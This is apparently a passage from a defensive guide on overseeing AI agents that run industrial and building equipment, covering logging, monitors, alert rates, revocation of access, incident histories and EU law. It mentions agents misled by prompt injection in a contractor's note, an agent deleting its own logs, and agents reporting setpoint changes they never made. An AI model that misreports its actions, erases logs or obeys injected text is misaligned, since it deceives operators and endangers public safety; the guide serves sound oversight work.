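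Refusals can be wrong too, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. The waterworks could review refused requests each week. If the agent keeps requesting 106 ppm and the operator would have approved it every time, the engineer can consider widening the first band. If an urgent correction falls outside the limits, the operator can make it at the control screen.

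Suppose the engineer reviews the 200 requests from a typical shift and finds that 150 stay between 95 and 105 ppm and 30 fall outside the fixed limits. The agent can carry out the 150 by itself, and the controller can refuse the 30. That leaves 20 for the operator, or one every 24 minutes, which is enough time to walk over and check the second probe.

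## Monitoring what agents do

On a typical shift at the waterworks, the agent changes the dose 150 times without human approval. All the changes are within the permitted range, but some may still be wrong. The waterworks therefore has to record what the agent does and check the record against what happens in the plant.

### What to record for each action

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask owners to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. A useful log entry for a dose change has eight parts.

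| What to record | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Dosing agent, run 88 | The agent's token |
| Requesting person | Night operator | The agent's token |
| Input | The operator's request, two probe readings, a contractor's note | The host |
| Tool | "Set dose" | The gateway |
| Arguments | Pump 2, 104 ppm | The gateway |
| Policy decision | Allowed without approval, 95–105 ppm | The gateway |
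| Device response | New setpoint accepted at 02:10 | The controller |
| Measured physical result | Chemical flow unchanged at 02:20 | A flow meter on the chemical pipe |

In this example the controller accepted the new setpoint, but the chemical flow didn't rise, perhaps because a valve had stuck. A log that ended with the controller's reply would show a successful change.

The entry draws on several systems, so each should record the same request number in its own log and keep its clock accurate. Otherwise an investigator has to match the records by hand. Refused calls belong in the log too, and so do changes to the agent's permissions, which ASD's ACSC wants owners to audit regularly. An investigator looking into an odd change the agent made on Tuesday needs to see that someone widened its scope on Monday.

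Inputs take up the most space in the logs. ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring prompts, memory, the model's internal reasoning and tool calls, and it acknowledges that the logs become large and repetitive. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the model reads 400 kilobytes of text before each one, saving all of that text would take 4 gigabytes a day. Most of it stays the same from one action to the next, so the host can save each document once and refer to it in later entries. The waterworks shouldn't drop the inputs altogether, because the contractor's note may be the only evidence of a prompt injection.

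Some tools also take actions that the gateway can't record. A "prepare monthly report" tool might query a dozen databases and email the result, while the gateway records a single call. Tools like this should log their own actions under the same request number.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of its mistakes. It may do this because of a hostile instruction, like the patching agent in the six agencies' example, or because it is deleting old log files to free up disk space.

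ASD's ACSC therefore recommends running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. At the waterworks, the host, the gateway, the controller and the flow meter would supply the log entries, and the agent would have no credential for the log store. The agent's stated reason for a change is still worth keeping, and the gateway can add it to the entry, labelled as the agent's statement.

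CISA advises sending the logs of privileged sessions out of the OT network, with no control path back in. An attacker who breaks into the log store then can't use it to reach the pumps. The logs also survive if an intruder wipes the plant's computers.

The owner has to decide what happens when the log store fails. For a dosing pump, the gateway should refuse the agent's writes until it can record them again, while the ordinary control program keeps running. If the agent continued without a log, its actions would be hardest to check when something had already gone wrong.

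Few people will read 10,000 log entries a day. ASD's ACSC suggests combining human review with automated analysis. A language model doing that analysis will read the same contractor's note as the dosing agent, and a hostile instruction in the note could mislead both. The analysing model should therefore be able to read the log but have no tools that affect the plant.

### Comparing the agent's report with an independent sensor

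Some of the agents that Joo and Kim tested reported setpoint changes they had never made, so an owner can't treat an agent's report as proof that a change happened. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and setting up alerts for when an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions.

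Reading the setpoint back from the controller would expose a change that the agent reported but never made, but it proves only that the controller stored a number. Similarly, a smart lock can correctly report that its bolt is out while the door stands open, and only a contact sensor on the door frame will detect that the door is open.

The sensor should also be separate from the one the agent relied on. Suppose probe A drifts and gives a pH reading that is too low. The agent raises the dose, and because probe A still reads too low, the increase appears justified. A second probe would show the error, provided it has its own power supply and sample pipe. The agent must not be able to recalibrate either probe.

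Physical results take time to appear. If treated water needs 20 minutes to reach the second probe, a comparison after one minute would flag every correct change. Two working probes also rarely agree exactly, so the engineer might set the alert to trigger when their readings differ by more than 0.3 pH for ten minutes. Because second sensors cost money to buy and maintain, the owner can start by adding them for the actions that are hardest to reverse.

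### Limited logging in old equipment

CISA's April 2026 zero-trust guide, published with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, assumes that an intruder has already got in. Intruders are hard to find in operational technology because old devices often record very little. A 15-year-old PLC may hold the current setpoint but no record of who changed it.

The guide recommends collecting evidence from around the device, including network traffic, process readings, database queries and the engineering files that contain its program. A network tap can collect the traffic passively by copying what passes along a cable. Many OT products can also send log messages in the common syslog format. Ideally, all of this data travels over a separate monitoring network, away from the traffic that runs the plant. CISA offers a free tool, Malcolm, that can interpret common industrial protocols.

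CISA recommends concentrating monitoring on the boundaries where the plant's network meets the office network or the outside world. A dosing agent's commands normally cross such a boundary, so that is a good place to monitor it. However, CISA's guide treats commands from outside the plant's network as a possible sign that the networks are poorly separated, and an agent in the office would send them all day. The waterworks should list exactly which commands it expects the agent to send to each pump, so that staff don't learn to ignore every outside command.

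A network tap can record that the dose changed but not which note led the agent to change it, so the waterworks still needs the gateway's log. The guide also warns that monitors inside the plant usually miss the misuse of remote access until harmful commands start to arrive. When intruders use the plant's own software and valid logins, their activity looks much like that of ordinary staff.

### Learned baselines and written specifications

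Baseline detection, one of two ways the guide describes to detect unusual behaviour, uses statistics to establish what is normal and flags departures from it. At the waterworks, if the dose usually changes by one or two ppm at a time, it might flag a jump of 8 ppm even though the rules permit it.

CISA calls this method "highly effective" in OT because the equipment does much the same thing every day. But the learning period has to include every way the plant operates. A detector trained on two dry weeks in July would raise false alerts at the first storm or filter cleaning. It would also treat any fault present during those weeks as normal.

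Specification detection compares behaviour with a written description of what is valid. The guide likens it to the design of simple safety systems. An engineer at the waterworks could specify that the dose must stay between 50 and 150 ppm, that it must not change while the pump is off, and that only the dosing agent or an operator may change it. The detector needs no learning period, and the engineer can explain every alert. But the detector only finds problems that somebody described in advance, so it misses a wrong dose inside the permitted range.

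When an agent's normal behaviour varies, a written specification works better than a baseline of past behaviour. A building assistant may answer questions about meeting rooms on Monday and investigate a heating fault on Tuesday, calling tools it has never used before. The rule "never unlock an outside door without approval" applies equally well on both days. A baseline fitted closely to Monday's work would flag most of Tuesday's, while one loose enough to accept both would also accept a lot of harmful behaviour. A new version of the model could immediately make either baseline out of date.

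The equipment the agent controls varies much less in its behavior, so baselines are still useful there. The waterworks could check the agent's calls against a specification and compare the pump's activity, the water's acidity and the network traffic with their baselines. If the agent raises the dose a little every night for a week, no single change breaks a rule, but comparing chemical use with its baseline will show the trend. CISA also suggests monitoring how often each system sends messages, which can reveal an impostor on networks where devices can't verify the sender.

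### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day, the detector would raise an average of 0.95 real alerts and about 100 false ones (9,999 × 0.01), so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take a person more than eight hours a day.

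| Detector | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| Two independent copies of the first, alert only if both flag | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| The first, applied only to 200 writes | 0.95 | 2 | 32% |

Cutting the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged to 0.01% makes about half the alerts real and leaves few enough for one person to handle. Catching more of the harmful actions hardly helps, because a detector that caught all of them would still raise 100 false alerts a day if it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

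If no better detector is available, the owner can get much of the benefit by requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alert. This cuts the false alerts to one a day, but it catches 90% of harmful actions instead of 95%. It works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. A check on the agent's command and a check on an independent sensor come closer to this than two language models reading the same log.

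The last row of the table assumes that 9,800 of the actions are reads and that the harmful one is a write. Checking only the writes removes almost all the false alerts, even though the detector itself is unchanged. The owner would then need another way to catch harmful reads, such as a fixed rule that flags any search for a face.

Reducing false alarms usually means that the detector misses more harmful actions. If the 0.01% setting caught only 60% of them, 38% of alerts would be real. The calculation assumes that the agent does something harmful every day. If it does so once a month, only about 3% of alerts are real, even at the 0.01% setting. The December 2025 guidance also warns that false alarms can distract operators and lead them to make errors.

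Alerts about breaches of a well-written specification are rarely false, so they can go straight to the operator's screen. Departures from a baseline can go on a list that an engineer reads each morning, unless they involve something that could cause harm before then. CISA considers operators' help essential in reducing false alerts. Operators know, for example, when an odd reading every Thursday is caused by filter cleaning.

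### The Norwegian dam intrusion of April 2025

On 7 April 2025, intruders got into the controls of a dam at Risevatnet, a lake in Bremanger in western Norway, and fully opened a valve, which stayed open for four hours. According to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), this released 497 litres a second more than the required minimum flow, or about 7.2 million extra litres in total.

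The accounts differ on how many of the dam's valves were involved. Fortune (2026) describes a system that controls one, while heise online's *Cyberattack* says that all of them opened. Heise's account, based on information from the security company Claroty, says the intruders used a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach through the web.

The dam's owner, Breivika Eiendom, noticed the unusual activity that day and told the authorities on 10 April, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Norway’s domestic intelligence suspects Russian trace in cyber sabotage of dam* also reports that staff detected the intrusion.

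Nobody was hurt, mainly because the riverbed could carry up to 20,000 litres a second and the extra water took up only about 2.5% of that. The size of the valve and the shape of the river would have limited the damage whether staff noticed after four minutes or four hours. At a chemical dosing pump, a four-hour delay could be much more serious. Owners should therefore work out how quickly each process can cause harm and set the time allowed for detection accordingly.

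A gauge in the river could have made detection much faster. A monitor that read it every five minutes and compared the flow with the planned release could have raised an alert after about 150,000 litres. This check against a written specification would have worked without information about who was logged in or whether their password was genuine.

The gauge would also need a lower limit, because the lake supplies a land-based fish farm whose licence requires a minimum flow in the river. NVE, Norway's water and energy regulator, fined the licence holder at the time, Steinvik Fiskefarm, 400,000 kroner after the river ran dry for 2 hours and 23 minutes in September 2017.

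In August 2025 the head of Norway's security service, Beate Gangås, blamed pro-Russian hackers for the dam intrusion. The Russian embassy called the statement "unfounded and politically motivated", according to Adomaitis in *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*. Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, said the security service was also investigating a second, undisclosed incident that the service considered connected. Havtil pointed companies to existing advice from KraftCERT, a Norwegian response team for industrial security. The advice included regularly scanning for exposed control systems and using a central log service that can detect unusual patterns.

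None of these accounts involves an AI agent. But if an agent with a valid login had misjudged the correct flow, the effect on the river would have been much the same, and the same gauge would have detected it.

### The privacy cost of logging camera queries and prompts

A log of what people ask an agent about camera footage can be as sensitive as the footage. Suppose a warehouse manager asks, "How often did Priya visit the first-aid room this month?" The log now contains a worker's name, a hint about her health and the manager's interest in it. If the log also stores the agent's answer and the pictures it used, these may remain there long after the warehouse deletes its recordings at 30 days. ASD's ACSC notes that agentic systems are attractive targets because they hold prompts, company data and keys.

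Logs also protect the people on camera. A regular review of who had viewed which cameras might have ended the Ring employee's spying on customers much sooner. Without a log, the warehouse couldn't tell whether the manager had asked about Priya once or every day.

The warehouse can keep some parts of each log entry longer than others. It might delete the wording of the request and the answer after 45 days, but keep the details of the search (user, agent, tool, camera and hours covered) for a year. It doesn't need to copy any pictures into the log, because an entry can point to the camera and time, which lets a reviewer find the footage until the recording expires.

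The log can replace each name in a search with a code that stays the same, because deleting the text of searches would hide repeated searches for one person. A reviewer could then see that a manager had searched 40 times for person 417, but not who that person is. The key that links codes to names should be stored separately, and opening it should require a second person's approval and be logged.

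Retention limits have to leave time for someone to find a problem. If the warehouse reviews its logs once a month and deletes prompts after 30 days, it will delete some just as the reviewer gets to them. A limit of 45 days leaves about two weeks to look into the oldest. When the reviewer finds a problem, a named person can preserve the relevant entries, with a date for deciding whether to keep them longer. The log store should delete routine entries automatically on a schedule that people set, so that no agent needs permission to delete logs.

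With a short limit on how long inputs are kept, if somebody discovers a prompt injection after three months, the agent's actions will still be on record but the text that caused them will be gone. The waterworks can keep inputs much longer than the warehouse can, because its agent mostly receives probe readings and maintenance notes, which contain little about anyone's private life.

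## Revoking access and returning to manual or conventional control

When the second probe shows that the waterworks' agent is adding too much sodium hydroxide, the night operator may start by deleting the agent's token, but this does less than it seems to.

### What a deleted token leaves behind

An agent's token may still work after the operator revokes it. An MCP server can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server that issued it. If the operator deletes the token only at the authorization server, an MCP server that checks tokens this way will accept the agent's copy until it expires.

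The gateway may also hold a cached authorisation, a saved "allowed" decision that it reuses for some minutes instead of checking again. Caching speeds up calls and keeps agents working through a short fault in the central service, but the gateway can keep allowing calls after somebody has changed the rule.

If a system checks permissions only when a task joins the queue, revoking an agent's access does not stop the tasks it has already queued. For example, a filter wash scheduled for 04:00 will still start even if the agent that scheduled it lost its access at 02:10. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 guest column in Water Online, calls for stop commands to cover such tasks.

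Sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job, may have their own credentials, so cancelling the main agent's credential doesn't stop them. An agent that has read a shared password may have copied it into a script, a log or its saved memory. Many systems check a login only at the start of a session, so a session on the jump host can stay open after staff disable the account.

Standing rules can outlast all of these. They run in the equipment's own software and don't use the agent's credentials.

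### Agent DVR's rules

Rules that an assistant creates in the camera recorder Agent DVR "carry on with no assistant connected", according to iSpyConnect. The software stores them as ordinary actions on the owner's server. If an owner asks an assistant to email her whenever somebody is at the side gate and later removes the assistant, the emails keep coming. She probably wants those emails, but she may not want a forgotten rule to keep switching on a smart plug by calling a web address.

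Some rules also keep sending pictures to an AI company after the assistant is removed. If a rule depends on a detail that the camera's detector can't recognise, such as a car's colour, the server sends the picture to the owner's AI provider with a yes-or-no question. The default limit is 30 questions an hour for each rule, so one rule could send up to 720 pictures a day.

Agent DVR's server settings list every assistant-made rule in one place, with the sentence the owner used to request it, what it covers, whether it is active, and a delete button. Including the original sentence helps because "tell me if a red car turns up" is much easier to judge than a set of trigger settings. A camera's own page also labels its assistant-made rules, but rules for a group of cameras or the whole system appear only in the central list.

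Expiry dates are less dependable. iSpyConnect says that a rule expires by itself, and a rule for "the next 6 hours" deletes itself after that time. But one of the company's examples, "Arm the system at 10pm every night", has no stated end, so the owner should assume it will run until someone deletes it. A group rule can also extend to more cameras after the assistant is disconnected, because it automatically covers any camera the owner later adds to the group.

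The list doesn't include the assistant's other changes. A camera it disabled stays disabled, so the owner also has to check the recording modes, the detectors and the camera groups. If the assistant connected locally without a login, she has no credential to cancel. She can switch off the server's connection for assistants, which shuts out all local assistants but leaves their rules running.

### How long access can last

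Suppose the waterworks issues 60-minute tokens and its gateway caches each authorisation for 15 minutes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent receives a token that is valid until 03:00 |
| Just after 02:00 | The operator stops the authorization server from issuing any more |
| Just before 03:00 | The gateway checks the token and caches "allowed" for 15 minutes |
| 03:00 | The token expires |
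| Just before 03:15 | The cached authorisation expires |

The agent can therefore send commands for up to 75 minutes after the operator acts. The controller's limit of 10 ppm an hour still applies, so the agent could raise the dose from 100 to 120 ppm in that time. A standing rule without an expiry date has no such time limit.

| What remains | How long it lasts | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
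| Token | Up to 60 minutes | Issue five-minute tokens for writes, or check each token with the authorization server |
| Cached authorisation | Up to 15 minutes more | End it when the token expires, and don't cache writes |
| Queued command | Until it runs | Give it an expiry time, and check permission again when it runs |
| Sub-agent | Until its own credential expires | End its access together with the main agent's |
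| Open session | Until it times out or someone closes it | Set a maximum length, and close it when the account closes |
| Copied password | Until staff change it | Keep it in a vault that the agent can't read |
| Standing rule | No end | Require an expiry date and a person to renew it |

If tokens lasted five minutes and cached authorisations expired with them, the delay would fall from 75 minutes to five, but agents would also stop sooner if the authorisation server failed. The waterworks should also be able to block a specific agent at the gateway, regardless of the cache, which can stop new commands within seconds.

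A 90-day limit on standing rules would stop forgotten ones from running for years, but it could end a rule that people depend on, such as the one that ventilates the cold store. The system should warn the owner well before a rule expires. A rule that protects people should run on a conventional controller, where it won't expire if nobody responds to a reminder.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000

A person or company can also keep access by keeping equipment. Vitek Boden worked for the contractor Hunter Watertech as site supervisor on a project to install a radio-controlled sewage system for Maroochy Shire Council in Queensland, Australia. He resigned on 3 December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job the following month.

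Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he then drove around the area at least 46 times between 28 February and 23 April 2000, using stolen equipment to send commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Police caught him with a company controller, a laptop and a radio in his car, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

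Deleting a user account would not have stopped the intruder. The system couldn't distinguish his equipment from the council's, so it worked like a shared password that nobody had changed when he left. Blocking one identity also does little if the system will accept another without proof. At one point an investigator excluded the false messages, but the intruder came back under another station's number.

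Abrams and Weiss found no sign that the contract between the council and Hunter Watertech covered security. They argue that contracts should apply the same personnel rules to a contractor's staff as to direct employees, including the rules for when somebody leaves. The council also had no emergency plan.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022) describes a slow recovery. The council first suspected a fault in the new system, and the contractor reinstalled it without solving the problem. When the central computer lost proper control, the council sent crews to run pumps by hand, but they couldn't prevent a large overflow on 26 March. The incident cost the council A$176,000 and the contractor more than A$500,000. Boden's last intrusion was in April, but the number of faults didn't return to normal until October.

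When a contract for a vendor's AI agent ends, the vendor may promise to delete its keys, but the building owner can't check every copy. The owner therefore has to replace each key and password in the building's systems and collect any gateway or laptop that the vendor installed.

### The order of work

The operator at the waterworks has to deal with both the chemical dose and the agent's access. The following steps deal with the water first.

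| Step | At the waterworks |
|---|---|
| 1. Make the process safe | Switch the dosing controller to local control and return the dose to 100 ppm |
| 2. Block new commands | Refuse the agent and its sub-agents at the gateway, and stop issuing tokens to them |
| 3. Cancel pending commands | Read the queues in the host, gateway and controller, then clear them |
| 4. End sessions | Close the agent's logins on the jump host and the operator screen |
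| 5. Change shared secrets | Replace the controller's password and any key the agent could read |
| 6. Remove standing rules | Delete them, or move the necessary ones to conventional control |
| 7. Verify at the device | Read the dose on the controller's panel and measure the chemical flow |

Many controllers have a local-control switch that makes them ignore setpoints from the network, so the agent can't overwrite the operator's correction. Without one, the operator has to take the first two steps almost together, or the agent may raise the dose again. The conventional program should start from the current dose and change it gradually, because a sudden jump can disrupt the treatment.

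Where stopping a process completely would be dangerous, the operator has to hand it to its conventional controller while it keeps running. CISA and its partners recommend that owners include ways to bypass or replace an AI system in their existing safety and incident procedures, and list the components that rely on the AI. For example, if the waterworks orders chemicals from the agent's forecasts, someone will have to place the next order by hand after the agent's access is revoked.

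Operators should read an agent's command queue before clearing it because some pending commands undo earlier ones. Suppose a building's agent reduces the ventilation for an hour and queues a command to restore it. If the operator clears the queue, the ventilation stays low, so the operator should restore it first. It may also be safer to let a command already under way finish, since a half-closed valve can be worse than a closed one.

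Staff should end the agent's sessions before changing passwords, because an agent with an open administrator session might be able to read the new ones. Disabling the agent's account is better than deleting it, because log entries will still point to an existing account. Before removing the queues and rules, staff should also save a copy for investigators.

The last step in revoking access must take place at the equipment, because the gateway can correctly report that it has blocked the agent while another route to the controller stays open. Staff can test for one by trying the old credential from the agent's computer with a harmless read, since a test write might take effect. They should then watch the controller for at least 75 minutes and at the times when any rule or queued task would have run. In a building that uses BACnet, they also need to check for commands the agent left in its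 priority slot.

The seven steps may take an hour or more, and an operator who isn't sure that anything is wrong will hesitate to start them at two in the morning. The waterworks could therefore provide a pause button that carries out only the first two. Any operator should be able to press it without asking permission, and nobody should get into trouble over a false alarm.

### When to cut the connection first

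Unplugging the agent's network cable is quick and works even if the gateway has failed or an intruder controls it. This is the right first step if harmful commands are arriving faster than the operator can correct them and the process is known to be safe without the link. Google's data-centre cooling, for instance, could return to its ordinary rules when operators turned the AI off.

Cutting the link is dangerous when the process depends on it. The link may carry the only alarm from an unstaffed site, or the command that keeps a fan running. A disconnected controller may also hold its last setpoint. If the agent has raised a chemical dose to 150 ppm, the dose then stays there, and the operator may lose the remote screen they could have used to lower it.

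Engineers should find out in advance what each controller does when it loses its connection. It may hold the last value, return to a preset one or shut down. The waterworks could have the gateway send the controller a signal every ten seconds, and set the controller to return to 100 ppm after a minute without one. Cutting the connection would then start the handover automatically.

Removing the agent's route is much less disruptive than separating the whole plant from the office network. CISA suggests that "soft segmentation", which divides the network at a carefully chosen point, may be a better first step than full isolation. It also wants the plan to state who may disconnect systems, when and where. If someone has compromised a safety network, CISA notes that shutting down early can keep the damage purely financial. But a plant may reasonably keep running if the problem is on an engineering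 computer that is already disconnected.

### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, reports that about 225,000 customers were affected. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) reports that more than 50 substations were affected. The companies believe the intruders had obtained valid credentials beforehand.

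The intruders also wiped computers that staff would have used to restore power. ICS-CERT reports that the intruders had scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect, a command that could run with no one logged in.

After the attack on the Ukrainian power grid, staff restored power by going to the substations, switching the equipment from automatic to manual and closing the breakers themselves. According to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, all service was back within three to six hours. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies affected, 80,000 customers lost power after an intrusion that began at 15:30, and all of them had it back by 18:56.

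Getting back to normal control took much longer. Two months later, all three companies were still running under constraints. SANS praised the staff but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

Manual work succeeded in Ukraine but failed to prevent the overflow in Maroochy. One reason may be that a breaker stays closed once someone closes it and blocks remote commands, whereas pumps have to keep up with incoming sewage. The intruder in Maroochy was also still active. An owner planning to run equipment by hand should therefore count the people it would take. Maroochy had 142 pumping stations, so if one crew could look after three, the council would have needed 48 crews on every shift.

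ICS-CERT advises owners to plan for the possibility that a control system is actively working against safe operation. In that case, staff can't rely on the operator screens, so they need gauges at the equipment and manual procedures on paper. ICS-CERT also recommends that operators control remote access, limit its duration and treat it like "lock out, tag out", the practice of padlocking a machine's power switch during repairs so that nobody can start it. At a waterworks, an operator could unlock the agent's write access for one job and lock it again afterwards.

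### Drills and manual skills

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), describes it as critical to rehearse cutting off remote access and separating control systems from other networks. CISA recommends that owners review their response plans at least every quarter and test them at least once a year, and that they do both immediately after events that raise the risk, such as a natural disaster.

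A yearly test is probably too rare for an agent whose tools and rules change every month. The waterworks could run a short drill each quarter, using a test agent with a queued command, a sub-agent, an open session and a standing rule. Staff who don't know what the test agent holds would try to remove its access. The most useful measurement is the time until the controller accepts its last command from the agent. If the gateway blocks the agent after 40 seconds but a queued command still runs at 12 minutes, the revocation time is 12 minutes and the queue needs fixing.

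Some drills should take place at night, with the usual small crew and without the engineer who designed the system. Staff can practise the riskier parts on a simulator or a disconnected controller first.

Operators need separate practice in running the process by hand, since CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skill. If a waterworks has 12 operators and one of them runs a shift by hand each month, each operator practises only once a year. With four such shifts a month, each would practise every three months.

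Manual shifts cost money, and a tired or rusty operator may dose less accurately than the agent. The waterworks can reduce this risk by choosing days with steady demand and putting a second operator on duty. It can't safely rely on manual control in an emergency if nobody is willing to run the plant by hand under normal conditions.

### Giving access back

A manager may want to restore the agent's access as soon as the dose is normal, but somebody should first find out what went wrong and fix it. If a contractor's note misled the agent, a new token won't help while the note is still in the agent's files or saved memory. If nobody can find the cause, the agent can go back to reading the probes but shouldn't get write access.

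SANS and E-ISAC advise returning control only to equipment that staff know to be good. CISA suggests using engineering software to compare a controller's running program with a backup. The backup must predate the problem, or both copies may contain the same bad program. CISA also advises keeping licensed engineering software on site, since staff may need it to restore the controllers.

The agent should return with new credentials and only those old rules that a person has reviewed and approved again. The waterworks could let it only read data for a week, then suggest doses for a month, before it changes any itself. When it starts changing doses, it might be allowed to choose only between 98 and 102 ppm without approval, instead of 95 and 105. The engineer responsible for dosing, rather than the manager whose budget depends on the agent, should decide whether to restore its access and write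 down what would make the waterworks switch it off again.

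## Checking the controls and assigning legal responsibility

Before the waterworks gives its agent write access again, somebody who didn't build the controls should check them. An internal auditor or an engineer from another plant could do this. CISA and its partners recommend regular security audits of AI systems in plants, or proof that the vendor has done its own audits.

### A short audit

The auditor needs documents that show what the owner intended, and must also test what the equipment does. The auditor should run the tests on a bench with a spare controller of the same model, a lamp in place of the pump, a copy of the gateway and a test agent with its own credentials. A camera test can use one camera and staged scenes, since CISA advises against exposing production data in test systems.

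| Control | Evidence to request | Harmless test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access list | The record, and an account export from each system | Pick five accounts and ask who or what uses each | Nobody can explain one |
| Permissions | Each agent's tools, and everything its credential permits | Call a tool outside its scope | The call runs, or the log has no refusal |
| Credentials | Expiry dates and storage places | Reuse a test token after it expires | Any system accepts it |
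| Fixed limits | The limits loaded in the controller | From 145 ppm, request 150 and then 151 | The controller refuses 150 or accepts 151 |
| Human approval | The list of actions that need it | Change a value after approval | The changed call runs |
| Monitoring | One day's log and alerts | Change the setpoint while the test flow meter stays still | No alert within the set time |
| Revocation | Timings from the last drill | Revoke a test agent that sends a command every ten seconds | The controller accepts one after the deadline |
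| Manual control | Operators' practice records | Run a simulator without the agent | The operator can't keep the dose in range |

The test of fixed limits starts at 145 ppm so that a request for 151 ppm breaks only the upper limit, since the increase is within the hourly allowance of 10 ppm. A request for 11,100 ppm would break the limits on both value and rate of change, so a refusal wouldn't show that both work. The auditor approves both requests so that a missing approval can't be the reason for a refusal.

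The auditor should send forbidden calls directly, using the test agent's credential. If the auditor instead asks the agent to make the call and the model declines, the permission remains untested. The auditor should also send a permitted call with each forbidden one, because a gateway with a loose cable would block every call and so pass a test that used only forbidden ones. To check the controller by itself, the auditor can switch off the gateway's rule on a test bench and repeat the forbidden call.

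A good result on the bench applies to the plant only if the settings match, so the auditor should compare exports from both.

Logs need a different kind of check, because a small sample can miss faults. If 10% of 10,000 entries were incomplete, an auditor who read 30 at random would still have a 4% chance of finding no incomplete ones (0.9³⁰). Ruling out a 1% fault rate with similar confidence takes about 300 entries. A simple program can check all 10,000 for missing fields, which leaves the auditor free to judge whether a few of them make sense.

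The six agencies advise combining the logs of individual agents into one that people can read, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of their guidance on agents. The auditor can test this by choosing one dose change and asking a colleague from another department to find in the log who requested it, which rule allowed it and what the pump did. If the colleague can't answer within an hour, an investigator working at night probably couldn't either.

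The owner should set the pass marks before the tests. If the controller accepts a forbidden write or a late command, the agent should lose write access until it passes a new test. A less serious fault, such as an outdated owner's name, can wait a week. The agencies also advise confirming an agent's privileges in a separate environment before it goes live, so the first audit should come before launch. Another should follow any change of model, tools or controller.

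### What the law requires

None of the joint government guidance is binding. The December 2025 document on AI in plants states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". But a contract can make such guidance mandatory, and a court may use the guidance to judge whether an owner took reasonable care.

| Law or standard | Whom it covers | Does it reach an agent's permissions? | Applies from |
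|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure | Providers and users of AI safety components at designated critical entities | Partly, through duties on logs, human oversight and security | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Providers and users of systems that identify people remotely | Partly, with extra checks on each match | 2 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium-sized and larger organisations in 18 sectors | Yes, through general access-control duties | In force, though some national laws are late |
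| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products and software | Indirectly, through the product's security features | 11 December 2027, with reporting duties since September 2026 |
| GDPR | Anyone handling personal data, except for purely household purposes | Yes, for footage of people | 2018 |
| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of North America's main power grid | Yes, for network access, though its staff rules concern people | In force |

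**The AI Act and infrastructure.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's infrastructure rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which could matter to a council that runs its own waterworks. The regulation also leaves most requirements for AI built into machinery to the EU's separate machinery law.

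The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat an AI system as high-risk infrastructure AI only if it is a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The operator must also be a "critical entity" designated by its government. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system falls outside the category when its operator lacks that designation, even if the operator's water could make just as many people ill.

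The Commission's draft counts an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk but not a tool that forecasts electricity demand. The dosing agent is harder to classify. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for purposes like performance optimisation, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health, and a badly wrong dose could do that. Under the draft, though, assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm, as the controller's limits and the interlock should. An agent with good independent limits might therefore not be high-risk. That is sensible as long as the limits work, so the owner should keep the audit results with the legal assessment and redo both if anyone changes the limits.

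The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

For systems that count as high-risk, the Act requires automatic logs, protection against attack and a way for people to intervene or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify what an access token may allow an agent to do or how long the token may last, so an agent with far too much access could still comply with much of the Act.

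According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, a system that identifies a burglary suspect from a camera on private property is high-risk under the AI Act. Systems that count people, or follow somebody by clothing colour without using biometric features, are not. At the warehouse, matching faces against a database of staff photos would therefore bring the agent under the high-risk rules, but searching for a missing pallet would not.

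Under the Act, two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. The log must also include the images that led to a match, so the warehouse could not keep all pictures out of it. The warehouse can avoid both duties by not giving the agent face search.

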